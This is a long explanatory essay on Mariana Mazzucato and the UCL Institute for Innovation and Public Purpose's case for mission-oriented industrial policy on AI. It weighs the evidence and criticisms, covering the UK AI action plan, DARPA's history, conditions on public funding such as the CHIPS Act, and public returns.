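# Mission-oriented industrial policy for AI: the approach of Mariana Mazzucato and the UCL Institute for Innovation and Public Purpose

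## Mazzucato's ideas and how IIPP applied them to AI

Mariana Mazzucato is an economist and professor at University College London (UCL) and the founding director of its Institute for Innovation and Public Purpose (IIPP). She studies the role of governments in technological change. Since 2022, she and several co-authors have applied her ideas to artificial intelligence (AI). They argue that governments should help decide what purposes AI serves, attach conditions to public funding for it, and secure a share of the gains for the public. Their starting point differs from that of risk-focused AI safety, which aims first to prevent severe harm from advanced AI through testing, safeguards and limits on development.

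IIPP is a university department that combines research with teaching and practical policy work. In its description of itself in Mazzucato's *Directing Growth* (2025), a working paper on industrial strategy, the institute says that markets result from dealings among public and private actors, so policy can shape them. The similarly named Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR) is a separate think tank that also writes on AI and public value.

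### The chain of reasoning

Mazzucato distinguishes between the rate of innovation, or how fast new products and methods appear, and its direction, or which ones appear and whose problems they solve. For example, two countries with equal budgets for medical research may develop quite different medicines. In *Mission-Oriented Research & Innovation in the European Union*, written after the European Commission asked her for advice on its research funding, Mazzucato (2018) said that governments have long known that innovation drives growth but have paid less attention to its direction.

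A technology's direction is not fixed in advance. In their April 2024 essay *Governments must shape AI's future development for the common good*, Mazzucato and Gernone argue that a dominant design emerges from a power struggle among corporations, government bodies and universities. Who prevails can affect how centralised and how proprietary the technology becomes. On this view, a government with no policy on direction leaves the choice to whoever is strongest.

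In her 2013 book *The Entrepreneurial State*, Mazzucato argued that public agencies have often funded new technologies through their uncertain early years, while private investors tend to arrive once a technology looks likely to be profitable. Her examples include the internet and satellite positioning. She calls a state entrepreneurial when it makes these early, risky investments.

Public value, as opposed to private profit, is value that many actors, such as agencies, firms, universities and workers, create together and that a society judges by goals it has set collectively. Mazzucato often complains that the rewards do not match the contributions. In *Directing Growth*, she uses medicines as an example. The US government invests more than $40 billion a year in health innovation, yet drug prices do not reflect that contribution, and 19 large pharmaceutical companies spent $297 billion on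 buying back their own shares between 2007 and 2016, equivalent to 61% of what they spent on research and development.

From this she concludes that the state may set goals for innovation and may also claim a share of the proceeds. These conclusions rest on different premises. The case for setting goals rests on the claim about direction, and would hold even for a technology funded entirely by private investors. The case for a share rests on the early public risk, so it is weaker where public money played a small part or taxes have already repaid it. The first conclusion also assumes that governments may choose goals on their citizens' behalf, and the second that contributors deserve a return. These are value judgements that the history of funding cannot establish. For choosing goals, the 2018 report proposes a procedure in which politicians offer a steer on topics of wide social relevance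 and the public takes an active part in choosing among them.

Economists often justify state action by pointing to a market failure, such as pollution for which the polluter does not pay. Mazzucato calls policy of this kind market fixing, since the state only corrects market failures, usually after they occur. She contrasts it with market shaping, in which the state influences from the start which technologies and markets develop. She similarly distinguishes redistribution, which taxes gains after someone has made them, from pre-distribution, which settles who will share the gains before they arise. The main instrument of pre-distribution is conditionality, which means requiring a firm to do something, such as reinvest its profits or keep the resulting product affordable, in return for public money, contracts or other support. One aim of pre-distribution is to limit rent, which is income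 from controlling something others need, beyond what creating value would earn. All of this depends on state capacity, meaning the skills, staff and institutions that a government needs to carry out its policies.

### How a mission works: plastic in the ocean

A mission is a concrete public goal, with a measurable target and a deadline, that many sectors must innovate to reach. Mission-oriented policy starts from such goals and directs funding, purchasing and regulation towards them. The model is the Apollo programme, which had an unambiguous goal of landing a man on the moon and bringing him back by the end of the 1960s. Mazzucato told the research-policy news service Science|Business that thirteen or fourteen sectors had to take part and that some of the hundreds of projects failed. She also warns against copying Apollo too closely, because the moon landing was mainly a technical feat,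 while social problems also involve politics and habits.

Mazzucato illustrates the steps with the ocean. She calls the United Nations' goal of conserving the seas and using them sustainably a challenge, something most people can support but too broad to act on. The 2018 report narrows it to a mission, "a plastic-free ocean", for which VoxEU, a site for economic policy research, gives her deadline as 2025. The European Union later set itself a target of cutting plastic litter at sea by at least 50% by 2030. This target is less sweeping, but it has the measurable quantity and the date that a mission needs under her theory.

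The next step is to set up projects across fields that rarely work together. Some teams would clear plastic from the water, while others would work on new materials, the health effects of tiny plastic particles, or ways to get households to recycle. The government defines the problem but doesn't prescribe a solution. Mazzucato calls this "picking the willing". The state backs whoever is prepared to work towards the goal, whereas older industrial policy tried to pick winning firms or technologies.

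Because nobody knows which solution will work, public money goes to a portfolio of projects through grants, prizes, financial instruments and purchasing. Mazzucato recommends a "stage-gate" rule, under which a project receives its next instalment only after it reaches an intermediate milestone. Managers should be free to move money away from projects that do not contribute, to raise the budget if that could make the mission succeed, and to close a mission that is clearly unachievable. Loans can also carry conditions. Mazzucato (2024), in *Policy with a Purpose*, gives the example of Germany's public development bank KfW, which offers low-interest loans for refurbishing buildings and writes off up to a quarter of the debt if the building meets energy standards.

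Purchasing rules then create demand. Governments worldwide buy about $13 trillion of goods and services a year, according to the same article, and procurement makes up 20 to 40% of public spending in the rich countries of the OECD. Contracts that used to specify a product can specify an outcome instead. For the ocean mission, a school system could require caterers to cut throwaway plastic by a given amount, which would give makers of new packaging a first large customer without telling them what to make.

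The 2018 report adds five tests for choosing missions. A mission should be bold and matter to a large part of society; have a target and a date; be ambitious but feasible; involve several disciplines, sectors and kinds of organisation; and allow more than one solution. These tests conflict somewhat with the report's approach to evaluation. Mazzucato insists that people must be able to tell definitively whether a mission has succeeded. Yet she also allows that a mission that misses its target may count as at least a partial success if it produces useful spillovers elsewhere in the economy, and she holds that static cost-benefit analysis would stop most bold missions at the outset. Counting spillovers is reasonable, since research often has unplanned benefits, but it makes failure harder to establish, and a government could use it to justify continuing a weak programme.

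### The 2022 working paper

IIPP applied this framework to AI in *Governing artificial intelligence in the public interest*, published in July 2022, four months before the release of ChatGPT. Mazzucato wrote the paper with Seb Krier, IIPP researcher Josh Entsminger and former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. It starts from the race among nations to lead in AI, which governments were pursuing mainly through horizontal policies, such as skills training, that apply across the whole economy. Such policies can raise the rate of innovation, but the paper argues that they neglect its direction. It proposes that states use a market-shaping approach to steer AI towards public interest activities.

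*Governing artificial intelligence in the public interest* opens with the claim about early risk. The US government led the funding of AI research and of the infrastructure that brought AI to market, and large technology companies still benefit from public investment that began in the 1950s. Early spending on computing capacity, for example, helped make the newer tools possible. The paper also argues that AI may deepen economic inequality and violate human rights if it spreads without regulation, and that some problems have already surfaced. Its proposed remedy covers both the development of AI and its diffusion, including who adopts a system and for what purpose. It also calls for a bolder global technology policy to align the relations between states and other actors.

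The authors call their recommendations limited. They offer them to help policymakers frame a market-shaping approach, which is more modest than a programme with budgets and agencies. "Public interest activities" is also a broad phrase. In the terms used in 2018, it describes a challenge and not yet a mission, because it specifies no quantity or date.

*Public Sector Artificial Intelligence Strategies* (Entsminger 2022), a separate paper that one of the four published in the same month, helps show how hard it would be to narrow the phrase down. It lists fifteen values that appear in European countries' AI strategies or in the critical literature. There is consensus in the strategies on only three of them (freedom, justice and fairness, and responsibility). The other twelve, including privacy, equality and democracy, remain contested. Even agreement on a value doesn't settle what developers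 should build or what inspectors should check. Any theory in which governments set collective goals for AI has to account for these difficulties, though disagreement over general values need not rule out agreement on a specific target.

Entsminger also applies the argument to governments' own use of AI, which was growing fast. A European Commission database listed 680 public-sector projects, up from 143 in an earlier count. He argues that no such use is merely technical. Software that sorts documents may carry little risk of error if a person reviews the results, but the office may then use it to cut staff or hand the work to a contractor, and so lose abilities it will later need. In his view, public purchasing can shape which kinds of AI firms develop, but better purchasing is only a first step.

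### From ethics to rents and infrastructure

The later texts are mostly short opinion articles for a general audience, and they restate the theory more than they test it. In December 2022, *AI in the Common Interest*, by Gabriela Ramos and Mazzucato, called for an "ethical by design" AI mission, backed by regulation and capable governments. Ramos was then responsible for social and human sciences at UNESCO, and the article draws on UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which 193 states had adopted. The article's main concerns are bias, surveillance, and the concentration of investment, with China and the United States accounting for 80% of private AI investment between 2013 and 2021. Ramos and Mazzucato want conditions on public funding and more openness from large technology companies, but they give most space to state capacity. They argue that years of outsourcing have left governments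 dependent on contractors, and that governments should be able to develop AI for sensitive systems without relying on the private sector.

In an April 2024 essay, Mazzucato and Fausto Gernone, a doctoral student at IIPP, shifted the focus to rents. They consider regulation such as the EU's AI Act necessary but insufficient, and call for "pre-distributive structures" that divide risks and rewards in advance. They fear that generative AI will concentrate value in a few companies' services, and that less of it will reach the artists whose work trained the models.

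This fear draws on the idea of algorithmic attention rents, which Mazzucato developed with Ilan Strauss and the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly. Cambridge Core's *Algorithmic Rents* (2024) announced an event at which the three discussed it. A platform's algorithm directs its users' limited attention. A young platform wins users by showing them what suits them best. Once they depend on it, the platform can sell the best places, so that sellers must buy advertising to reach customers who would earlier have found them anyway, and users see worse results. The extra income is a rent because it comes from control over access, not from a better service. The forecast that AI systems will go the same way rests on an analogy, and its strength depends on how AI companies earn their money. A company that relies on subscriptions has less reason to sell its users' attention than one that relies on advertising.

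Well before she applied the idea of rents to AI, Mazzucato (2019) accused digital companies of extracting massive rents from consumers and workers with technologies that the public sector had first developed. In February 2025 she added a new focus on cloud computing, the renting out of computing power from large data centres. In *Resisting digital feudalism*, an article carried by PubAffairs Bruxelles, she observed that even an AI model that cost nothing to build would need the cloud services of Amazon, Microsoft or Google to run. She proposed a legal requirement for platforms to disclose how their algorithms allocate attention, and pointed to EuroStack, a plan for European chips, cloud services and data under public-interest governance.

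The second article of that month, *Governing AI for the public interest*, criticises the UK government's AI plan. Mazzucato wrote it with Tommaso Valletti, a former chief competition economist at the European Commission, and Project Syndicate published it on 11 February. In the version Arab News reprinted, they put the three companies' share of the cloud market at 67% and call computing power the main bottleneck in AI development. They ask for compulsory audits of algorithms, a windfall tax and public AI infrastructure.

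Unlike conditions on funding, disclosure rules, audits and taxes also bind firms that don't seek government support. This matters because the largest AI companies may not want the funding much. But these measures also bring the programme closer to ordinary regulation and competition policy, from which it was meant to differ in the earlier texts.

In *The Common Good Economy*, published in the United States on 8 September 2026, Mazzucato (2026) argues that the way a society pursues its goals, through participation and reciprocity, matters as much as the goals. She also returns to her original argument linking public risk to public reward, and applies it to AI in a passage included in a *Fortune* extract, *The state is America's biggest venture capitalist. Tesla and Solyndra prove it* (Mazzucato, 2026). She argues that because taxpayers bore the early risks of AI, it is reasonable to set public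 missions for the technology, attach conditions to funding and purchasing, and let public institutions keep a stake.

The missions she suggests there are "advancing healthcare, climate action or democratic participation". Under her 2018 definition, these are challenges rather than missions. Neither the extract nor any of the four articles includes a mission for AI with a target and a deadline, as the ocean mission has. Ramos and Mazzucato's "AI mission" also departs from the theory because it focuses on a technology, whereas a mission should focus on a problem. The UK plan did set a target of increasing publicly controlled computing power twentyfold by 2030. But computing power is a means, and a government can meet such a target without having decided what the computers are for.

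## Should governments steer what AI is built for, and can they?

Mazzucato's argument for steering AI depends heavily on timing. Mazzucato and Gernone quote the software pioneer Mitch Kapor's line "Architecture is politics" to argue that a technology's design and infrastructure do more than regulation to determine who can use it and who benefits. Companies and funders settle much of that design early. Once other firms have built products on it and customers rely on them, changing it is expensive, and a regulator may be able to do little more than forbid particular uses.

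Mazzucato and Gernone use the EU's AI Act as their example. Regulators called the first draft "future-proof" in April 2021, then had to rework it when ChatGPT appeared a year and a half later. The two still expect the Act's ban on AI in biometric policing to stay relevant however the technology changes. But such rules leave large companies to decide what AI is for. Writing in PubAffairs Bruxelles, Mazzucato urges governments to act while the technology and the ways of making money from it are still evolving.

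### Telephones, the internet and GPS

The historical case for government steering begins with the telephone industry, which the US government mostly regulated while leaving innovation to private monopolies. In 1955, AT&T persuaded the Federal Communications Commission to ban a device that reduced noise on receivers, claiming that only AT&T could enhance its network. By contrast, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, helped coordinate the internet's early design around the "end-to-end" principle, under which the network only delivers data and treats all of it alike. Anyone online could start a new service without asking the network's owner. Mazzucato and Gernone doubt that private firms alone would have chosen such an open design.

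That is plausible, but the comparison supports less than they want. A public body imposed the telephone ban at a monopolist's request, which is what critics of industrial policy fear. The internet's neutral rules for moving data also did not stop a few firms from dominating search and online retail. Google and Amazon became gatekeepers on top of the open network, as Mazzucato and Gernone themselves complain.

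GPS, the satellite positioning system, fits the argument about timing even less well. The US Department of Defense designed it for military use and degraded the public signal for security reasons. When civilian use overtook military use, the Clinton administration made the system more responsive to civilian and commercial users, and many navigation, logistics and location services followed. This change came after the technology was finished, and it worked because the government owned the satellites and could change the terms of access. GPS is therefore better evidence for public ownership of infrastructure than for early intervention.

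### DARPA's thousand-word target

Mazzucato also credits DARPA with funding Siri, Apple's voice assistant. The agency's first large speech programme, Speech Understanding Research, looked much like a mission. Lawrence Roberts, who ran DARPA's computing office, started it in 1971 against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of US support for computing, reports that Roberts wanted a system that could understand 10,000 English words spoken by anyone. An advisory board proposed limiting it to 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken by a limited number of people in a quiet room. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years, mainly to five research groups.

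HARPY, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, came closest to the target and may have exceeded it. Researchers could not agree on whether it had, because nobody had specified the tests in detail at the start. Some DARPA managers thought the programme had failed, and the agency ended it without funding the five-year follow-up that Roberts had intended. J.C.R. Licklider, a member of the advisory board, later said that the project had met its main objectives but had not produced a conspicuously good device. Other observers blamed the short-term goals, which they thought premature for such an undeveloped field.

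The most successful commercial product to grow out of the programme used an approach outside the mainstream of AI. James and Janet Baker, graduate students at Carnegie Mellon, ignored grammar and meaning and relied on statistics, such as the probability that certain words would follow one another. They later founded Dragon Systems, which won DARPA contracts from 1986 and released a general-purpose dictation program in 1997. DARPA had resumed large-scale speech research in 1984, this time agreeing on evaluation methods with the researchers beforehand. Its annual tests spread the best techniques quickly, though they may also have narrowed the range of approaches.

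This record supports Mazzucato's advice to fund several solutions at once, and it shows how much a mission depends on a well-defined test. But DARPA only set a target for what speech recognition systems could do, whereas IIPP wants governments to choose a social purpose for AI.

DARPA also had more leverage than governments have now. A $7,500 grant from the Rockefeller Foundation and contributions from industry paid for the field's founding event, the 1956 Dartmouth workshop. The US Air Force and Navy then funded much of the early work, and DARPA provided most US support for AI research from the 1960s through the 1990s. Companies contributed throughout, and IBM, for example, kept working on speech after DARPA stopped.

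Since then the balance has shifted towards business. In the 1960s, the US government spent about 2% of GDP on research and development (R&D) and business about 1%, but these shares have since swapped, according to Pethokoukis (2025) in *Federal R&D Funding Is Even More Valuable Than Washington Thinks*. His figures don't isolate AI, but large companies clearly lead there too. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. By 2023, Microsoft, Google and Amazon were far outspending traditional Silicon Valley investors in deals with AI start-ups, according to Kaltheuner, Saari and colleagues in *Redirecting Europe's AI Industrial Policy*. DARPA could set the agenda in 1971 because it provided most of the money, whereas a government today has to influence companies that can often do without its funding.

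### The UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan

The UK government tried to gain such influence in January 2025 with its AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the entrepreneur Matt Clifford developed. Technology firms committed £14 billion alongside a multibillion-pound public investment. The government wanted to increase public computing power twentyfold and use AI to improve public services and cut their costs.

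In the article that Arab News reprinted, Mazzucato and Valletti objected that the government was allocating billions to projects without clear objectives. They feared the money would go to foreign cloud companies, which would also gain control over public data, and cited the National Health Service's deal with the US company Palantir as an example to avoid. They also distrusted the more optimistic growth forecasts. The economist Daron Acemoglu had estimated that AI would add at most 0.07% a year to productivity over the next decade, while Philippe Aghion had estimated 1.3%. Many of those who promised the largest gains stood to profit from public investment, and the head of Microsoft UK chaired the government's industrial strategy council. If the growth did not come, the country could be left with a larger deficit and crucial infrastructure under foreign control.

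Mazzucato and Valletti instead want the state to be an "investor of first resort" for smaller firms and to give British ventures priority over dominant foreign ones. They also think proposals to reverse Google's purchase of the London company DeepMind deserve consideration. This preference for domestic firms is hard to reconcile with Mazzucato's principle of "picking the willing", since a foreign company may be more willing than a British one to work towards a public goal.

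Oliver Smith, a consultant who once worked in Tony Blair's strategy unit, also thought that the plan put the technology first. In the Future Governance Forum's *The AI opportunity*, Smith pointed to the AI Growth Zones, areas where data centres get faster planning permission, and asked why a government whose mission is growth would not reform planning everywhere. Smith also doubted that AI tools would rescue a health service that still treats too many people in hospital when they need care in the community.

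A year later, the UK government's progress update, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), reported that the government had met 38 of the plan's 50 actions. It had opened Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, committed £2 billion to computing and designated five Growth Zones. An accompanying infographic showed AI computing capacity rising from 2 exaFLOPs in 2024 to 21 in 2025 (21 billion billion calculations a second). The target for 2030 was 420, so nearly all of the promised expansion was still to come. Companies had by then pledged £68 billion, but the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, warned against trying to "outrun the US or China" on data centres, according to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*

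Some of this resembles what Mazzucato and Valletti proposed. A new Sovereign AI Unit has up to £500 million to support UK companies and has already put £8 million into data for drug discovery. The closest thing to a mission is an even smaller project. The government is paying for an AI tool to help planning officers and wants it to halve the processing time for the simplest applications, with regional trials set for May 2026 and national use for 2027. This project addresses a public problem and has a numerical target and a date. Counting completed actions is a weaker measure, because a government can complete an action without improving any service.

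### Public AI infrastructure

Mazzucato and Valletti want the UK to have public AI infrastructure that follows the EuroStack model. They would organise and connect existing assets, and would not necessarily replace those of the large technology companies. The hard question is how much of the infrastructure a government would have to own. *Public AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, takes up Ramos and Mazzucato's 2022 argument and divides AI into three layers: computing, data and models. It defines infrastructure as public to the extent that it is openly accessible, serves stated public goals and is under democratic control.

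Few projects would meet that standard at every layer, because most would still depend on commercial chips and cloud services. Governments have more room to act on data and models, such as by paying for training data in languages that existing datasets cover poorly. The article recommends reducing dependence on commercial systems without competing against them, but also calls for public models with capabilities as close to the frontier as possible. These aims conflict because frontier models are the most expensive to build.

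In February 2025, Mazzucato took some hope from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which appeared to have matched its rivals with much less computing power. Kaltheuner and colleagues are warier, because European AI start-ups tend to build applications on other companies' models and cloud services. Public money for European AI could therefore mainly benefit the incumbents it was meant to challenge.

### The case against missions

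The UK plan's weaknesses might only mean that ministers applied the theory badly, but Henrekson, Sandström and Stenkula (2023) criticise the theory itself in *Moonshots and the New Industrial Policy*, which introduces a collection of essays critical of missions. They see economic progress as a process in which many entrepreneurs experiment independently and the market selects among their attempts. They argue that policymakers lack the information this process produces, and that a public agency faces no market that would expose its mistakes. Mazzucato's portfolios answer part of this objection because officials need not know the solution in advance, but officials still have to choose the problem and decide which projects continue.

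Henrekson and colleagues also expect missions to favour vested interests over newcomers, because politicians, officials and interest groups have their own aims. They say the EU earmarked €430 billion of its €1,000 billion Green Deal for hydrogen technologies. If so, a programme that Mazzucato advised on came close to the old practice of picking winners.

Their other main objection concerns Apollo. They cite the economists Dominique Foray, David Mowery and Richard Nelson, who argued in 2012 that Apollo and the Manhattan Project each had to develop a particular technological capability, and could end once they had it. Social problems rarely have such a clear end point. In 1971, President Nixon called for an effort against cancer like the one that had taken people to the moon, and the campaign fell far short. Mazzucato agrees that social problems are different, and narrows them to measurable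 targets for that reason. A target gives a programme an end point, but officials may neglect whatever the target leaves out.

The critics have a selection problem too. Henrekson and colleagues quote Josh Lerner of Harvard Business School, who wrote that for each effective government intervention there have been "dozens, even hundreds, of failures". But most private start-ups also fail, and investors judge a portfolio by its total return. The two camps have hardly debated these points. Mazzucato dismissed an earlier volume of criticism on Twitter as an attack on a strawman, and IIPP's deputy director, Rainer Kattel, called it "intellectually embarrassing".

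DARPA's Strategic Computing Program is an example from AI of a programme that fell short. DARPA announced it in 1983, partly in response to Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, with a planned budget of $1 billion over ten years. It aimed to produce an assistant for Air Force pilots, a self-driving vehicle for the Army and a battle-management system for the Navy. These projects needed fundamental advances, whereas Apollo's engineers could draw on established science, and the National Research Council found that contractors had difficulty meeting the milestones. The programme also attracted private investment into costly computers specialised for AI, a market that collapsed when ordinary workstations improved. More than 20 of the programme's 30 main contractors for software and AI were established defence firms. This is consistent with capture, but it could also be because defence firms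 are the obvious choice to build defence systems.

Some of DARPA's wider spending on AI still paid off. A former director reportedly said that one system, which the US military used to plan troop and supply movements in the Gulf War, justified the agency's entire investment in AI. Mazzucato would count this kind of spillover as partial success.

### What the studies measure

Individual cases can support either side, so economists have looked for average effects. Deleidi and Mazzucato (2019) analysed US data from 1947 to 2018 in *Mission-Oriented Innovation Policies*, a working paper that a journal published in revised form in 2021. They used military R&D to represent mission-oriented spending and modelled how it moves over time with other government spending, private R&D and GDP. To estimate causal effects, they assumed that military R&D can affect the other three within a quarter but does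 not respond to them in the same quarter. They found that military R&D raised both GDP and private R&D by more than general public spending did.

Boysen-Hogrefe (2023), in *Is the Supermultiplier Nil?*, obtained similar results with Deleidi and Mazzucato's method. Boysen-Hogrefe then corrected each series for inflation with its own price index, instead of one general index for all, and modelled levels instead of growth rates. With these changes, the effect on private R&D shrank, and the effect on GDP became negative after nine quarters. In data from 1984 onwards, private R&D temporarily declined after a rise in military R&D, perhaps because government and business now compete for the same researchers.

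Ciaffi, Deleidi and Mazzucato (2026) reply in *Directed Innovation Policies and the Supermultiplier*, defending the assumption about timing by arguing that governments need more than a quarter to change their budgets. They also object that Boysen-Hogrefe reported only percentage responses at each date. They prefer the cumulative multiplier, which is the total change in GDP over a period divided by the total change in public spending. Suppose that $1 billion of extra spending raises GDP by $3 billion in one year and lowers it by $1 billion in the next. The response is negative in the second year, but the cumulative multiplier over both years is 2. Their new estimates again show strong effects, which remain broadly similar when they drop one decade of data at a time.

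The disagreement may come partly from how long the studies track effects. Boysen-Hogrefe's graphs cover five years. SUERF's *The impact of public defence R&D spending on private R&D spending*, which examines EU and OECD countries, finds that private R&D does not respond significantly at first, then grows to a peak around the ninth year.

Kantor and Whalley's *Moonshot* (2025) gives a less favourable assessment of the moon programme itself. It uses declassified CIA documents to identify the US industries and counties that already specialised in space-relevant technologies before the race began, then follows manufacturing from 1947 to 1992. NASA contractors' research increased output, employment and capital in space-related sectors, but the overall economic effects were modest. Ciaffi and colleagues give the multipliers as about 0.3 during the space race and 0.4 afterwards, so a dollar of spending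 added well under a dollar to output. They note that an earlier draft put the multipliers at 2.4 and 3.8, which shows how unstable such estimates can be.

These results count against the promise of economic growth that often accompanies missions, but they don't show that missions fail, since Apollo reached its goal. In *Building an Entrepreneurial State in the UK*, Mazzucato describes growth as the result of the investment that missions require. She points to the $242 billion of private clean-energy investment that companies announced after the US passed its Inflation Reduction Act, but the announcements don't show what the companies would have done without the subsidies.

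None of these studies compares a mission with an equal research budget spent without one. Deleidi and Mazzucato compare missions with general public spending, so their result could be due to research alone. GDP is also a poor measure of the direction of research. Ciaffi and colleagues found statistically similar effects for military and civilian R&D, which suggests that the purpose of research may matter little for growth, even if it matters for other reasons.

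### State capacity and a fair test

Mazzucato responds to doubts about officials' competence by arguing that governments have lost expertise but can rebuild it. She blames the loss on higher private-sector salaries and on outsourcing to consultants, which she and Rosie Collington call "the Big Con". In *Policy with a Purpose*, she recommends investing in public-sector skills and experimental government labs, and tracking social and environmental results as well as economic ones.

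Governments can at least recruit AI experts. The UK government says that its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, has more than 100 technical staff, including former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Such experts can tell whether a contractor's system works, but they cannot know in advance which uses of AI people will find valuable. That second kind of knowledge is closer to what Henrekson and colleagues have in mind. A government could gain it only by running trials and stopping those that fail. *Industrial Policy Requires Experimentation*, a largely sympathetic reply to Mazzucato in Boston Review, argues that this is hard for bureaucracies because they have incentives to judge new policies by quick, easily counted results.

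Supporters of missions should also specify beforehand what skills and powers a state needs to carry one out. Otherwise they can blame every failed mission on a weak state, and no failure will count as evidence against missions.

A fair test would give similar research budgets to programmes with and without a mission, and fix the measure of success before work began, which DARPA failed to do in 1971. The UK government could run a smaller test with its planning tool, using regional trials before national use to compare processing times and errors in councils with and without it. Records of who received public money would show whether established firms took most of it, and a register of all programmes, including cancelled ones, would prevent either side from choosing only favourable examples. To test whether governments can change AI's direction, researchers could check whether projects on public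 computers pursue aims that companies neglect. If missions repeatedly did better than ordinary programmes with the same budgets, critics would find it hard to maintain that officials cannot choose well. If missions did no better, IIPP could still argue that AI should serve public goals, but it would need another method of reaching them.

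## What the public should get back from AI: conditions, shares and taxes

Mazzucato argues that a government has a claim on the profits of technologies it paid for because taxpayers took the early risks. That claim could hold even if the government were bad at choosing missions. Besides conditions on funding and purchasing, she suggests in the *Fortune* extract from her book that the public could collect its return through shares in the company, licensing, or public ownership of data. In 2025, she and Valletti also proposed a windfall tax.

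The history of AI funding supports some of these instruments better than others. A government can set conditions or obtain a shareholding or licence only when it has something new to offer. It cannot add terms to the research contracts that DARPA signed in the 1970s, and most people who own shares in AI companies today had no part in those contracts. It can tax gains from old research, but the tax falls equally on companies that made little use of that research. The public's share from a new contract is better based on the risk it takes in that contract than on what DARPA spent fifty years ago.

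### How Mazzucato and Rodrik classify conditions

Mazzucato and the Harvard economist Dani Rodrik set out their theory of conditions in *Industrial Policy with Conditionalities* (2023). They say a subsidy carries a condition only if the firm must also do something it would normally regard as a cost, such as raising wages or training staff. Exporting more in response to an export subsidy does not count, because that is what the subsidy pays for.

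They sort conditions along four dimensions. The first is the behaviour the government wants from the firm. It may want access to the product on fair terms, as when AstraZeneca agreed to supply the Oxford Covid vaccine without profit during the pandemic. It may want to steer firms towards a goal, as KfW does with its energy standards for buildings. It may want a share of the profits, like the royalties Israel collects on products developed with its research grants. Or it may require the firm to reinvest its profits, for example in research or training.

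The second dimension is whether the terms are fixed or negotiable. KfW publishes a fixed scale of debt relief, whereas developers bidding for Scottish offshore wind sites set their own commitments for spending on suppliers and could later update them. A developer that spends less than 25% of its final commitment does not get its lease.

The third dimension is how the two sides divide losses and gains. Germany's contracts with heavy industry cover the extra cost of low-carbon production, and firms must pay money back if that production becomes cheaper than the conventional kind. The last is how the government measures and monitors compliance. ARPA-E, the US agency for energy research, set a cost target of $100 per kilowatt-hour for new storage technologies, and it can withdraw money from projects that fall behind.

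The same classification applies to subsidised computing power. Suppose a government gives a start-up £10 million of time on a public supercomputer to build a tool that reads chest X-rays. Requiring the start-up to train a model would not count as a condition, because that is what the computing time is for. Capping the price that public hospitals pay would be an access condition. Requiring the tool to work on the older scanners in poorer districts would set a direction. The government could also take a 2% royalty on sales until it had received £30 million, or require the start-up to spend part of its profits on training radiographers.

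Fixed terms would keep small awards cheap to administer, while a large award might justify negotiation, because the firm knows more than officials about what is feasible. The public would lose its £10 million if the tool failed. If it succeeded, the royalty would repay that sum once sales reached £500 million, and would reach its ceiling at sales of £1.5 billion. The fund would break even, before interest, if one project in three reached the ceiling and the rest returned nothing. Officials could monitor progress by releasing the computing time in instalments, each depending on the tool's accuracy on scans its developers had not seen.

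Mazzucato and Rodrik propose judging a condition by whether it made the firm do something it would not otherwise have done, and by whether the public value was worth the cost. They call the second question much tougher. Their paper does not try to measure either across its cases, which they did not select at random, so their classification is more useful for drafting a contract than for predicting whether it will work. They also found that explicit profit-sharing is rare.

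Much depends on the officials who manage the contract. Borrowing from the sociologist Peter Evans, Mazzucato and Rodrik say that a state needs to be close enough to firms to learn what they can do, and independent enough to discipline them. They argue that conditions protect against capture because firms must give something in return for public money. Conditions offer this protection only if officials are willing to stop the money when a firm doesn't meet them.

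### The CHIPS Act and the abundance critique

The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 offered about $53 billion to expand domestic production of semiconductors, the chips that AI and most electronics depend on. Some $39 billion was for building and modernising factories. Companies could not use the money to buy back their own shares or pay dividends, and the government favoured applicants that promised to avoid buybacks more generally. Companies with projects above $150 million had to submit plans for childcare for their factory and construction workers, and had to share profits with the government if returns rose well above an agreed threshold.

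A ban on using public money for buybacks is easy to satisfy, because a company can spend the grant on its factory and use the cash this frees to buy shares. Giving preference to companies that limited all their buybacks was a stronger measure. Mazzucato and Rodrik found the Act unclear about what would happen if an audit went badly, except under the provisions that bar recipients from significantly expanding chip production in China for ten years.

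Mazzucato thinks the conditions could have gone further. The minimum wage standards covered only labourers and mechanics, and companies did not have to give local communities a formal role in decisions. She would have put workers on company boards and protected their right to organise.

Supporters of the "abundance" agenda, who say excessive regulation and planning hold back growth, object that such conditions impede investment. Mazzucato replies that every contract has terms, and that conditions can stimulate innovation by making firms invest to qualify. She accepts that too many would stifle enterprise, and she and Rodrik warn against a "shopping list". The two sides therefore disagree about how many conditions are too many, and neither offers a number.

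The investment that followed the CHIPS Act does not show whether companies were willing to accept the conditions on its grants. Mazzucato and Rodrik report that the incentives attracted around $50 billion, but companies could also claim a 25% tax credit for building in the United States, and the credit did not require a childcare plan or profit-sharing. On a $10 billion factory, the credit would be worth $2.5 billion, while the direct grant would typically be between $0.5 billion and $1.5 billion. Companies may have found the conditions tolerable, or they may have invested mainly for the credit. Comparing firms that claimed only the credit with similar firms that also sought grants would help to distinguish these explanations.

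The NEIS Center guide *Industrial Policy Conditionality* also warns that badly designed social conditions can make taking part too burdensome. It adds that the good historical examples all come from East Asia in the 1980s and 1990s, and that debates neglect technological uncertainty. South Korea, for example, could tie cheap credit to export targets because foreign customers would judge the quality of the goods. No equally simple measure exists for an AI system meant to improve schools or hospitals.

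Estevez (2023), in *Multi-Solving, Trade-Offs, and Conditionalities in Industrial Policy*, recommends that governments identify the trade-offs first, so that they decide openly which goals to sacrifice. For a public computing programme, officials would have to say how much delay they would accept for each extra condition. That seems better than setting a long list of conditions or none at all.

### Tesla and Solyndra

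Mazzucato's best-known example of a missed reward is the US government's support for the electric carmaker Tesla. In her account, the Department of Energy issued nearly identical loan guarantees in 2009 to Tesla ($465 million) and the solar manufacturer Solyndra ($500 million). When Solyndra went bankrupt two years later, the government bore the cost. It received nothing from Tesla's success, because it was entitled to three million Tesla shares only if the company failed. She puts Tesla's share price at around $9 in 2009 and between $258 and $479 in 2013.

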